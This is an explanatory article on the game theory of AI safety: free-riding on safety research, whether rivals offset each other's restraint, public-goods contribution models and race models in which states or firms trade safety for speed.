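# Free-riding on AI safety research and the incentive to raise risk when a rival holds back

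## The three claims and the game theory behind them

Free-riding on AI safety research is the tendency of countries to spend too little on making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe because each benefits from what the others spend. Safety research here means work that lowers the chance of an AI system causing a catastrophe, including alignment research, which aims to make systems pursue what their developers intend. Such a catastrophe would harm every country, whichever country's system caused it, so research that makes it less likely protects even countries that paid nothing for it. Economists call such research a public good because everyone can use it without paying and without leaving less for others.

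A similar problem affects restraint, a country's or company's decision to slow, limit or pause its own AI development. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development in September 2026. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic study of two rival firms, starts from the usual obstacle to such calls, which is that each firm may expect its rival to continue while it waits.

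These worries lead to three claims. In the last, "shared risk" means the chance of a catastrophe that harms every country.

1. Countries will underinvest in safety research and free-ride on one another.
2. If one country shows restraint, a rival will respond by going faster or taking more risk (offsetting).
3. A country may gain by making the shared risk larger, or safety work smaller, in order to change what a rival does (deliberate risk-raising).

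The claims sound alike but depend on different conditions. Free-riding requires only that other countries benefit from safety research without paying for it, so even two friendly countries with nothing to compete for would do it. Offsetting requires a prize worth competing for and a rival who does best by speeding up when its opponent slows down. It is far from obvious that a rival would do best this way, since a slower opponent also gives it less reason to hurry. Deliberate risk-raising requires a rival who notices the growing danger and backs away from it. If the rival doesn't notice or doesn't care, the country that raised the risk has only made its own position worse.

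A country that neglects safety, speeds up or raises the risk also endangers itself, which gives it a reason to avoid all three. How much this restrains the country depends on what it believes about the technology.

### The danger that countries share

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause and severity. The causes are misuse by people, misalignment (a system pursues goals that conflict with what people want) and systemic effects that no single actor intends, such as mass unemployment. Catastrophic risks affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery, while existential risks leave none. Both are relevant here, but local harms, such as those from a biased lending algorithm, are not.

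Loss of control is the clearest case of a catastrophe that crosses borders. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence, an AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly every cognitive task, would overpower any existing military. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant this assumption and argue that a superintelligence that escaped its developers' control would then threaten the state that built it as much as that state's enemies. They take no position on how likely this is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint on whether states might choose to pause, call loss of control a "public cost" and contrast it with the threat from nuclear weapons. An engineered pathogen would cross borders too. Domination by a rival whose AI works as intended harms the loser but benefits the winner, so it is part of the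 prize in the race rather than the shared risk.

Safety research and restraint lower the shared risk in different ways. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries developing advanced AI. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger from every later system. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a year of it cuts the later danger to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. A pause ends the danger that comes from training stronger systems, while the danger from existing systems continues and safety work can go on. A country that publishes its safety findings can make its rival's systems safer as well as its own. A country that holds back removes only the danger from its own systems, and it loses ground to its rival.

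### Best responses, substitutes and complements

A player's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, each player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. No player can then gain by changing its choice alone, though the outcome can still be bad for all of them.

Suppose a safety programme costs the country that runs it 3 and is worth 2 to each of two countries. The programme is worth 4 in total, but a country that pays for one spends 3 to get 2, so in equilibrium neither pays and both get nothing. If both ran a programme, each would get 4 for the 3 it spent and come out ahead by 1.

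Suppose that a research programme costs 3 and is worth 4 to each country, and that a second one would only repeat the first. Each country will pay for the programme if the other does not, but its best response to the other paying is to keep its money. Economists call these choices strategic substitutes because more from one country makes the other do less. Choices are strategic complements when more from one player makes the other do more, as would happen if the research came in two halves, each useless without the other.

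When the programme is worth only 2, the choices are neither substitutes nor complements, because a country refuses to pay whatever the other does. Similarly, a rival that would race regardless is a serious problem for a country considering a pause, but it is not offsetting the pause. Strictly, offsetting requires restraint to be a substitute, so that more restraint by one country leads to less by the other. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds something closer to the reverse in a model of three AI companies. When one slows to the pace that would be best for them jointly, the others slow part of the way too, though Gan adds that this response depends on the structure of the prize.

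### Three games

Which pattern fits an AI race depends on what the racers believe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows this with a simple model in which two countries each choose to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 0. If only one races, it wins, and if both race, each wins half the time. The game is zero-sum unless the winner loses control of its AI, which happens with some probability and is a catastrophe for both countries. Suppose winning is worth 20, losing −20 and catastrophe −180.

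In the first case, the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent. A country that races alone expects 19 from winning (95 per cent of 20) and −9 from catastrophe (5 per cent of −180), for a total of 10. The country that paused expects −19 from losing and −9 from catastrophe, for a total of −28. If both race, winning and losing cancel out and each expects −9. The tables list A's payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
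|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −28, 10 |
| A races | 10, −28 | −9, −9 |

Racing is A's best response whether B pauses (10 against 0) or races (−9 against −28), and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to race, although each would prefer that both paused. These payoffs reflect a belief that winning would be very valuable and probably safe. The essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that AI will remain a prisoner's dilemma because a lead in AI does not wear out with use, whereas overfishing ruins the fishery and so shrinks the reward for cheating. It also reasonably points out that the prize need not be real as long as the racers believe in it. But it concedes that the game would move towards a stag hunt if racers came to expect to lose control of what they build.

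To see that happen, raise the chance of catastrophe to 20 per cent and change nothing else.

| Stag hunt | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −52, −20 |
| A races | −20, −52 | −36, −36 |

If B pauses, A does best to pause (a payoff of 0 rather than −20). If B races, A does best to race (−36 rather than −52), since the danger exists either way and racing gives A a chance of winning. The game has two equilibria, both pausing and both racing, and both countries prefer the first. It is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma and think it describes a race to superintelligence correctly.

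In the essay's set-up, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the badness of catastrophe. With the numbers here, that threshold is 10 per cent. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both named probabilities of 10 per cent or more. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, draws a similar line. Countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Much of the disagreement over which game AI resembles is therefore about the size of the danger and of the prize.

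Both tables assume that two racers create no more danger than one. Suppose instead that a lone racer has time to be careful and runs a 5 per cent risk, while two racers push each other into cutting corners and run a 20 per cent risk.

| Chicken | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −28, 10 |
| A races | 10, −28 | −36, −36 |

If B pauses, A does best to race (10 against 0). If B races, A now does best to pause (−28 against −36), because a reckless two-way race is worse than losing. There are again two equilibria, and in each one country races while the other pauses. The name comes from two drivers who head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

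As a rival becomes more likely to pause, a country has more reason to pause in the stag hunt and less reason to in chicken. With these numbers, it should pause in the stag hunt if it puts the chance that its rival will pause above 4/9 (about 44 per cent), and in chicken only if it puts that chance below 4/9. (Each game also has an equilibrium in which both countries choose at random, each pausing with probability 4/9.) *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes in a footnote that trust usually helps cooperation but weakens the incentive to cooperate in games like chicken. The two countries' pauses are complements in the stag hunt and substitutes in chicken, so chicken is the only one of the three games that produces offsetting in the strict sense.

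Deliberate risk-raising also fits naturally with chicken, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on strategic dilemmas, pairs the game with brinkmanship. In the tables, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken differ only in the cell where both countries race. A country stuck in that cell at −9 could turn the prisoner's dilemma into chicken by making a two-way race more dangerous, for instance by cutting the safety work that such a race would depend on. If the rival then believes that the country will race regardless, the rival's best response is to pause, and the country gets 10. If the rival does not believe it, both may end up at −36. The rival can also try the same tactic.

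All these payoffs already include the danger each country poses to itself, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. That danger restrains countries less than one might expect, because each counts only its own share of the harm. If two racing countries could cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, each would gain 1.8, so each would give up at most 1.8 for a reduction worth 3.6 to the pair. Fear of the rival can also outweigh the danger to oneself. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will choose to build superintelligence.

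Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a country must consider a catastrophe before it will pause. In their model, a country that pauses may still win, and would then win safely, so pausing gives some protection even if the rival races. They put the risk from racing at 15 per cent. If the two countries are equal, the winner takes the whole prize and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give two thresholds. A country will match a rival's pause once it rates a catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It will pause while the rival races only if that ratio is at least about 8.9. Above the higher threshold, both countries pause whatever the other does, so they need no agreement.

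By the same arithmetic, safety research can leave countries worse off. Suppose it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If two countries were already racing, their payoffs improve from −36 each to −9. If they were pausing together, their payoffs fall from 0 each to −9, because the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma and racing is now each country's best response. Taking more risk because the technology has become safer is called risk compensation. Unlike offsetting, it can happen without anyone holding back.

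### States and companies as players

The players in these tables are countries. In other models they are companies, which are subject to countries' laws, so a result about companies may not hold for countries.

Enforcement is one difference between a race among companies and a race between countries. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies do not race each other to the bottom on safety because customers, liability law and regulators make unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. A government could use law and regulation in the same way on its own AI companies. No government has authority over both the United States and China, so a pause between them has to depend on what each gains from it.

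Companies and states also have different stakes. A company can lose no more than it can pay, which gives it reason to underweight the worst disasters, whereas a state has its whole population to lose. But a state may also have more to fear from coming second. Katzke and Futerman assume that states rank being at an adversary's mercy alongside extinction. If the payoff for losing in the stag hunt falls from −20 to −180, the game remains a stag hunt, but a country needs to be 80 per cent confident that its rival will pause, rather than 44 per cent, to be willing to pause itself.

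Borders also hinder remedies that work among companies. In Gan's model of companies, racing firms slow to the jointly best pace if they all publish their capability findings at once, because then none can get ahead. Gan notes that published findings would also reach foreign rivals. In Gan's model of two countries, some domestic rules that make the leading country's own AI safer raise the risk to the world when the other country keeps racing. These rules slow the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability.

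Models of states also have a weakness, because they treat a country as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues leave out firms' tactics and assume that countries guide the firms. Roussel and colleagues admit that treating a country this way is a simplification, because a ruling party in the United States faces a presidential election every four years and may prefer a policy that brings benefits before the vote to one that serves the country in the long run.

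## Public-goods models: who pays for safety research

These models treat each country as a single decision-maker, which makes it possible to calculate how much each would spend on safety research. In the game below, no country gains by being first, and the only thing at stake is a catastrophe that would harm them all. Any shortfall in spending therefore comes from free-riding alone.

### A contribution game

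There are N countries, and each would lose L in a catastrophe. Each decides how much to spend on safety research, which costs 1 per unit and which every country can use. If S is the total amount of research, the probability of catastrophe is

p = p₀ · exp(−kS)

where p₀ is the probability with no research at all and k measures how productive the research is. Each unit removes the same fraction of whatever danger remains, so early units do more than later ones.

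One more unit lowers p by about kp, which saves each country kpL. A country that counts only its own loss spends until kpL falls to 1, the cost of a unit, which happens at p = 1/(kL). Countries that decided jointly would count the saving to all N of them and spend until p = 1/(NkL).

In an invented example, two countries have p₀ = 0.2, L = 1,000 and k = 0.02. Acting separately, they stop after 69 units of research, at a risk of 5 per cent, whereas acting jointly they would fund 104 units and reduce the risk to 2.5 per cent. If they split the cost equally, each country's spending plus expected loss totals about 85 in equilibrium and 77 at the joint optimum, compared with 200 if there is no research.

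The two countries in this example free-ride, but they still fund some research and get most of the benefit it could bring them. They fund it because the first unit is worth 4 to each of them, whereas the countries in the earlier example refused to pay 3 for a programme worth 2. If L were below 250, the first unit would be worth less than it cost and neither country would buy it.

The shortfall in research grows with the number of countries. Ten identical countries would still stop at 69 units and a risk of 5 per cent, because each country's own saving is unchanged, but their joint optimum is 184 units and a risk of 0.5 per cent. The shortfall is ln(N)/k, which does not depend on L, so a worse catastrophe raises actual and jointly optimal spending by the same amount, provided countries were already spending something.

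### Who pays

When the countries are identical, the model determines how much they pay in total but not how they divide it. Two countries paying 35 each is an equilibrium, and so is one paying 69 and the other nothing.

That changes if one country, B, has half as much to lose as the other, A, so that its L is 500. On its own, B would pay for 35 units and stop at a risk of 10 per cent. A wants to reduce the risk to 5 per cent, so it will bring the total up to 69 units whatever B pays. At that total, another unit is worth only half its cost to B, so B cuts its contribution and A makes up the difference until B pays nothing. A's expected cost is then 119 and B's is 25.

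This is the standard result about alliances. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) concluded that members will devote too little to an alliance's common purpose and that larger members will pay more than their proportional share, and they supported both conclusions with data from NATO and the United Nations. In the contribution game, the larger member is the country that has, or believes it has, more to lose from a catastrophe, which may not be the country with the biggest AI industry. Countries also have a reason to hide their fears. If B had as much to lose as A but convinced A that it had only half as much, B would pay nothing.

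### Crowding out

If an outside donor, such as a foundation, pays for 10 units of research, the two countries still want a total of 69, so they cut their own spending to 59 and the risk stays at 5 per cent. Contributions here are strategic substitutes of the most extreme kind, because each donated unit displaces a full unit of the countries' own spending. Only a gift of more than 69 units would lower the risk, and by then the countries would be paying nothing.

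In *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, the economists Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) studied a more general version in which contributors have limited wealth. If a little wealth moves from one contributor to another, the total contributed does not change. The contributor who lost 5 gives 5 less and the one who gained 5 gives 5 more, so both have as much left for themselves as before. A larger transfer can change who contributes, and then the total changes too.

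There are reasons not to take this result literally, though if it held exactly it would discourage anyone who funds safety research to lower the risk. Barbieri and Malueg extended the model to contributors with private information and found that a gift can displace less than its own value, or more. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, pointed out that in the pure model the share of people who give shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Charity doesn't work that way, so he concluded that a realistic model needs other motives for giving. Governments presumably have other motives too, such as prestige or pressure from voters.

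A gift can displace only money that governments would otherwise spend, so if they fund little safety research because they haven't taken the danger seriously, most of the gift adds to total spending. It may also lead them to spend more. If the research convinces the two countries that p₀ is 0.4 rather than 0.2, they would want 104 units in total instead of 69.

### Summation, weakest-link and best-shot goods

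The contribution game adds all research into one total. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods that depend on total effort from two other kinds. A weakest-link good depends on the smallest effort, as a flood wall is only as good as its lowest stretch. A best-shot good depends on the largest effort, so smaller efforts add nothing. The table applies each rule to the two identical countries.

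| Type | Equilibrium | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | 69 in total, risk 5% | 104 in total, risk 2.5% |
| Weakest link | Both spend the same amount, from 0 to 69 each; risk between 20% and 5% | 69 each, risk 5% |
| Best shot | One spends 69 and the other nothing, risk 5% | One spends 104, risk 2.5% |

With a weakest-link good, no country can rely on another's work in place of its own, so free-riding disappears and the countries' efforts become complements. The countries instead face a problem of trust, as in the stag hunt, because neither will spend more than it expects the other to spend. Unequal stakes do more harm in this case. If B has half as much to lose, it stops at 35 units, A has no reason to go further alone, and the risk stays at 10 per cent. A would then gain by helping to fund B's research. With a best-shot good, the countries have to decide which of them does the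 research, and the one that does it still does too little.

Alignment theory looks like a best-shot good, because researchers need to discover a working method only once. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, classifies it this way, using a similar scheme by the economist Scott Barrett and assuming that governments lead AI development. Barrett's examples of "single best effort" goods include asteroid defence, which at least one country will probably find worth providing alone. Wulfsohn infers that, without a race, governments would probably make a substantial attempt at the technical problems.

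A sceptic might think the comparison with asteroids is only partly right, since nobody knows in advance which line of alignment research will succeed.

If each unit of research has a small, independent chance of solving the problem, the chance that all of them fail is exp(−kS), where S is the total across countries. This is the same as the contribution game, because the chance of finding an answer depends on total effort, even though one answer is enough for everyone. Wulfsohn's prediction then holds for the first 69 units, which some country would fund, and fails for the next 35.

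A safety theory reduces risk only when developers apply it, and each project has to apply it to its own systems. Suppose that the two countries' systems each account for half of the original 20 per cent risk and that a country's spending makes only its own system safer. Each country then spends 35 and leaves its system with a 5 per cent risk, for a total of about 10 per cent. If they decided jointly, each would spend 69 and the total risk would fall to about 5 per cent. Each spends less when deciding alone because it ignores the benefit to the other country, but neither cuts its spending in response to the other's.

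The least careful developer is the closest thing in AI safety to a weakest link. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, argues that unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone. It therefore calls for basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever developers build or deploy AI. Unlike with a true weakest-link good, though, one developer can still lower the total risk alone. If A cuts its own system's risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent while B's stays at 10 per cent, the total falls from about 20 per cent to about 11. But nearly all the remaining risk then comes from B, and A can do little more to reduce the total by working on its own system.

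Blomquist and colleagues also give examples of the other two types. Breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) would be best-shot goods. Shared standards for assessing safety would need a combined effort, because developers could otherwise move to places with laxer rules.

Barrett's scheme also includes "mutual restraint" goods, which countries provide by not doing something, such as not spreading nuclear weapons. Wulfsohn places in this category the danger that one country captures the benefits of superintelligence for itself. According to Barrett, mutual-restraint goods need no cost-sharing but are hard to enforce, while enforcement is not normally a problem for single-best-effort goods. Paying for research and holding back from a race are therefore different problems, and a solution to one may not help with the other.

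### How far safety research is a public good

In practice, a country can keep its findings secret, although the discussion so far has assumed that every country can use them. Other countries still benefit from the lower risk. Blomquist and colleagues note that states may withhold safety tools to preserve a technological lead, even where sharing them would make everyone safer. They expect such restrictions to be temporary, because AI researchers have usually published their papers and code openly. Researchers may stop doing so during a serious rivalry between states.

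Secrecy stops a country from using research it did not pay for, but the same spending then reduces risk by less. In the example of the two separate systems, research that each country keeps to itself makes only its own system safer, so the two countries spend 69 units between them and end up with a risk of about 10 per cent. When they share their results, the same spending lowers the risk to 5 per cent.

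Some safety results are useless to others even when published, because they concern one system or one use of it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this with a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, which lose money when the model produces toxic output or bad advice. The provider's safety training helps all the firms, though it transfers imperfectly to their particular uses, while a firm's own safety training helps only that firm. The provider's effort again crowds out the firms' effort. As the provider does more, the firms do less, and their cuts exactly offset the safety they gain from the provider until they stop spending altogether.

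In Tsoy's model, companies also pay for some safety voluntarily, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Competition therefore generally pushes the firms' safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may still spend too little, because it cannot recover the full value of its safety work through its fees. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which matters because customers can punish a company for a rude chatbot but have no comparable way to reward it for slightly reducing the chance of a global disaster.

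Regulation can shift the burden of safety along the same supply chain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a case in which a regulator sets a low safety standard for the specialists who adapt a general-purpose model but none for the company that made it. The company can then do less safety work, knowing that the specialists must make up the difference, and the final product may be less safe than it would have been without the rule. Setting suitable standards for both avoids this. Tsoy, who includes competition among the downstream firms, does not find the backfiring effect, so it may depend on the details of the economic model.

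Private value reduces the risk in the contribution game, but it does not remove free-riding. Suppose each country recovers half the cost of every unit it pays for through better products. Each unit then has a net cost of 0.5 to that country, and together the countries pay for 104 units and reach a risk of 2.5 per cent. That was the joint optimum without this private value, but the optimum has now moved to 139 units and 1.25 per cent. The shortfall is still 35 units, and the risk is still twice the optimal level. Later studies of NATO made a similar correction to Olson and Zeckhauser's theory by treating defence spending as producing several benefits, some shared among allies and some kept by the country that pays.

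Much of the private value of safety research comes from its overlap with capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Blomquist and colleagues think some safety work is separate from capabilities, including tests, incident-response procedures, and shutdown mechanisms. Other work, such as alignment and reliability research, also tends to make systems more useful. The line is hard to draw, and the paper itself puts interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) on both sides. It uses interpretability as an example of research that can advance capabilities, and later lists interpretability tools among the work that might credibly be kept separate.

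The overlap between alignment and capabilities research gives a country a reason to fund alignment research but also a reason not to share it, since a rival could use the results to build stronger systems. Safety work with little overlap is safer to share but benefits its funder less. If this is right, free-riding should be worst for the tests, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms that countries could most easily share. The overlap also makes free-riding harder to detect, because a country or company can describe capabilities work as safety research and claim to have contributed its share.

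Blomquist and colleagues also worry that calling safety a global public good may make it seem like everyone's job and so weaken the responsibility of the few states and companies that build the most advanced systems. Companies that expect to have to share their findings may also invest less in producing them. But a great power may find safety worth paying for regardless of what others do, as A does in the example.

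### Waiting for a rival to find out

Firms can learn whether a technology is safe by using it as well as by researching it. A company that releases a new kind of AI system risks an accident, and its competitors learn from the outcome without taking that risk. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) ask when this leads firms to hold back and when they rush instead. In their two-period model, each of two firms can either launch immediately or test its product privately and decide later. The model leaves out how much the firms spend on safety.

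Illustrative numbers in their formulas show how waiting works. Both firms use the same technology, so their products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60 per cent chance that they are unsafe. A firm with the whole market earns 1 per period from a safe product. An unsafe product costs it 1 in liability, after which it withdraws the product. Firms that launch together split the market and the liability. Private testing catches an unsafe product 80 per cent of the time. A firm that launches first with a safe product keeps 60 per cent of the market when the other follows. The table gives expected profits, with A's first.

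| | B launches | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A launches | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.04, 0.16 |
| A waits | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.09 |

A earns more by waiting than by launching, whether B launches (0.16 against 0.10) or waits (0.09 against 0.04), and the same holds for B. Each would rather leave the experiment to the other, so both wait, although both would earn slightly more if both launched.

The opposite happens if being first is worth more and tests are better. If the first firm keeps 90 per cent of the market and testing catches 90 per cent of unsafe products, each firm does best to launch whatever the other does, and each expects 0.10 instead of the 0.14 it would get if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. In intermediate cases, each firm launches only if it expects the other to, for fear of missing out.

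As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the model's outcome shifts from a race to the bottom, to firms launching too little, and finally to no firm launching early, which is then the right outcome. Similar technologies can make either problem worse. They let a firm learn more from its rival's launch, which gives it more reason to wait. But they also make it more likely that both products are safe and that the two firms will compete for the same market, which raises the value of launching first.

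"Too little" here means too little for the firms' joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that when an accident would do society far more harm than the firms would have to pay for, and the two periods count about equally, society does best if neither firm launches early. In that case, free-riding on a rival's experiment does some good because it delays a launch that should not happen yet. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and prevent any further harm. That is reasonable for many accidents, but an irreversible catastrophe would also harm the firm that waited.

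## Race models: how much safety rivals choose when the danger is shared

In a race, safety takes time as well as money, so a competitor that spends longer on it may lose the prize. The contribution game did not include this risk, because safety cost only money and no country gained by being first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on. In it, teams that could belong to companies or countries compete to build the first very powerful AI.

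### Two teams and one prize

Each team has a capability, x, which measures how fast it could build the AI without precautions. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. Its score is x − s, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever safety level the loser chose.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, and both teams get 0 if there is a disaster, whichever of them causes it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this treats the disaster as existential, destroying the value of the technology for everyone. If one team wins safely, the other gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

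Suppose that both teams know each other's capability, A leads B by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose full safety, B could win with a safety level just under 0.7, which would be worth almost 0.7 to it, compared with 0.5 for letting A win. A therefore has to lower its safety to 0.6, where B no longer gains by overtaking. To win, B would then need a safety level below 0.3, which would be worth less to it than the 0.3 it gets by losing (half of 0.6). A wins, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

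In general, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.5 would remove the risk in this example. If the teams are exactly level, both cut safety to zero and disaster is certain, however slight the enmity. Each wants to set its safety just below the other's, much as two shops selling the same goods undercut each other's prices, even though both teams would rather lose to a safe rival than have a disaster.

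### More teams and more information

The teams may not know each other's capability, or even their own. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, averaged over their possible capabilities.

| What the teams know | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 12% | 33% |
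| Both capabilities | 10% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has little reason to cut safety, because a small gain in speed will probably not decide the race. A team that knows it is weak cuts more. When both capabilities are known, teams that are far apart can take more care, but teams that are close cut safety drastically. If enmity is high, the danger added by close races outweighs the safety gained in uneven ones, so the race is most dangerous when the teams know most about each other.

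*Racing to the precipice* also concludes that extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. When teams know only their own capability and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with five. At an enmity of 0.1, though, it falls from 10 per cent with two teams to 3 per cent with five. The best of five teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and at low enmity it uses most of that advantage for safety.

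These results depend on two strong assumptions: that the smallest advantage wins for certain and that only the winner's system is dangerous. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes both in a model of two states competing for a military technology. In this model, a higher score only makes winning more likely, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much more likely. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 99 per cent when it is 50.

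Less decisive races are usually safer, because cutting corners adds less to a rival's chance of winning. Low decisiveness can also reverse the finding that public knowledge of both rivals' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, that finding holds only when decisiveness exceeds about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time. Whether rivals should reveal their progress therefore depends partly on how predictable the research is.

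Decisiveness is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how confident the participants sound, with the atomic bomb as their example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the path to a bomb was much clearer, and the United States was putting far more money into speed. The example fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have made it hurry anyway.

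The other change brings free-riding into the race. In the earlier case of two teams that know nothing about their capabilities and have an enmity of 1, both choose full safety if only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If both systems contribute equally to the danger, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50 per cent. Caution slows a team down as much as before, but now removes only half the danger. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in an earlier version of the study, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, add that losers tend to be less capable teams, which choose less safety when they know they are weak.

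### Waiting until the technology is safer

In the models so far, competitors choose a safety level once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states can wait and learn before they deploy. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels. In each period, each state decides whether to wait or deploy, and which version to deploy. If the race is still undecided at the end of the period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

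A state can deploy the strongest version its knowledge allows, or a weaker one that it understands better. At levels 1 and 2, a deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or do neither. The strongest version is the most likely to win and also the most likely to cause a disaster. If both states deploy, the one with the stronger version gets the first attempt. If the versions are equally strong, a coin toss decides which state goes first. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

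The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, which is below 1, so both states consider a disaster worse than losing. Stafford and colleagues report the lowest-risk equilibrium when the model has several of the kind they study.

#### Risk compensation

Making the strongest version safer can make the race more dangerous. In one of the paper's illustrative settings, both states are at level 2, and each has a 25 per cent chance per period of reaching level 3. A weaker version wins 45 per cent of the time, causes a disaster 5 per cent of the time and otherwise does neither. The strongest version does neither only 5 per cent of the time. The table shows how the chance that the race ends in disaster changes as the strongest version becomes safer.

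| Risk each time a state uses the strongest version | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% (both use the weaker version) | 32% (both use the strongest) |
| 25% | 9% (weaker) | 26% (strongest) |
| 20% | 21% (strongest) | 21% (strongest) |
| 7% | 7% (strongest) | 7% (strongest) |

When enmity is 0.3, reducing the strongest version's risk from 25 to 20 per cent raises the total risk from 9 to 21 per cent, because both states switch to that version. The total does not fall back to 9 per cent until the version's own risk falls to about 8 per cent. When enmity is 0.6, the states switch earlier, once the version's risk falls to about 34 per cent. They therefore already use it at every risk in the table, and each reduction in its risk lowers the total.

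Risk compensation is therefore more of a concern between moderate rivals than between bitter ones. Even so, more enmity in the model either raises the minimum risk or leaves it unchanged.

The result requires that states would otherwise use a safer option, and that the safety improvement is too small to offset the added danger of switching. Stafford and colleagues suggest fully autonomous weapons as a possible case. Major powers have not fielded them for fear of errors, and a partial improvement in safety might persuade governments to go ahead while substantial risks remain. Researchers could avoid this by working on the safety of the weaker, safer option, or by waiting to share results until they reduce the danger enough. But if states are already using the dangerous version, waiting prolongs risks that the research could have reduced.

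#### The follower's gamble

Suppose one state has reached level 2 and the other is still at level 1. The follower can deploy only a technology it barely understands. If it expects to lose by waiting, its payoff from waiting is −e. Suppose deploying at once gives it a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Its expected payoff is −0.2 − 0.6e, which is better than −e if enmity is above 0.5. If its chance of winning were only 5 per cent, it would deploy only if enmity were above 0.8.

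A follower cuts corners on safety when it badly wants to avoid losing and its inferior technology still has a fair chance of winning. If it caught up, it could deploy an equally strong version that it understood better, with less risk of disaster, so a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A close race is more dangerous if enmity between the states is moderate or the follower's technology is poor, because the follower then waits while it is behind and starts deploying once it draws level. At the lowest levels of enmity, neither state deploys until one has mastered the technology, so there is no risk in either kind of race.

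The leader may respond to a desperate follower by taking more risk itself, to win before the follower causes a disaster. It has this motive only because the danger is shared. But Stafford and colleagues find that the follower gambles under similar conditions even when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

Armstrong and colleagues' model reaches the opposite conclusion, that two known rivals are in most danger when they are level. The results differ because only the later model gives rivals a reason to wait, since two level states can each hope to master the technology first. In Armstrong's model, teams can only undercut each other on safety, and the winner takes the prize immediately. Which model fits AI better depends on whether a country that is level with its rival believes it has time to wait.

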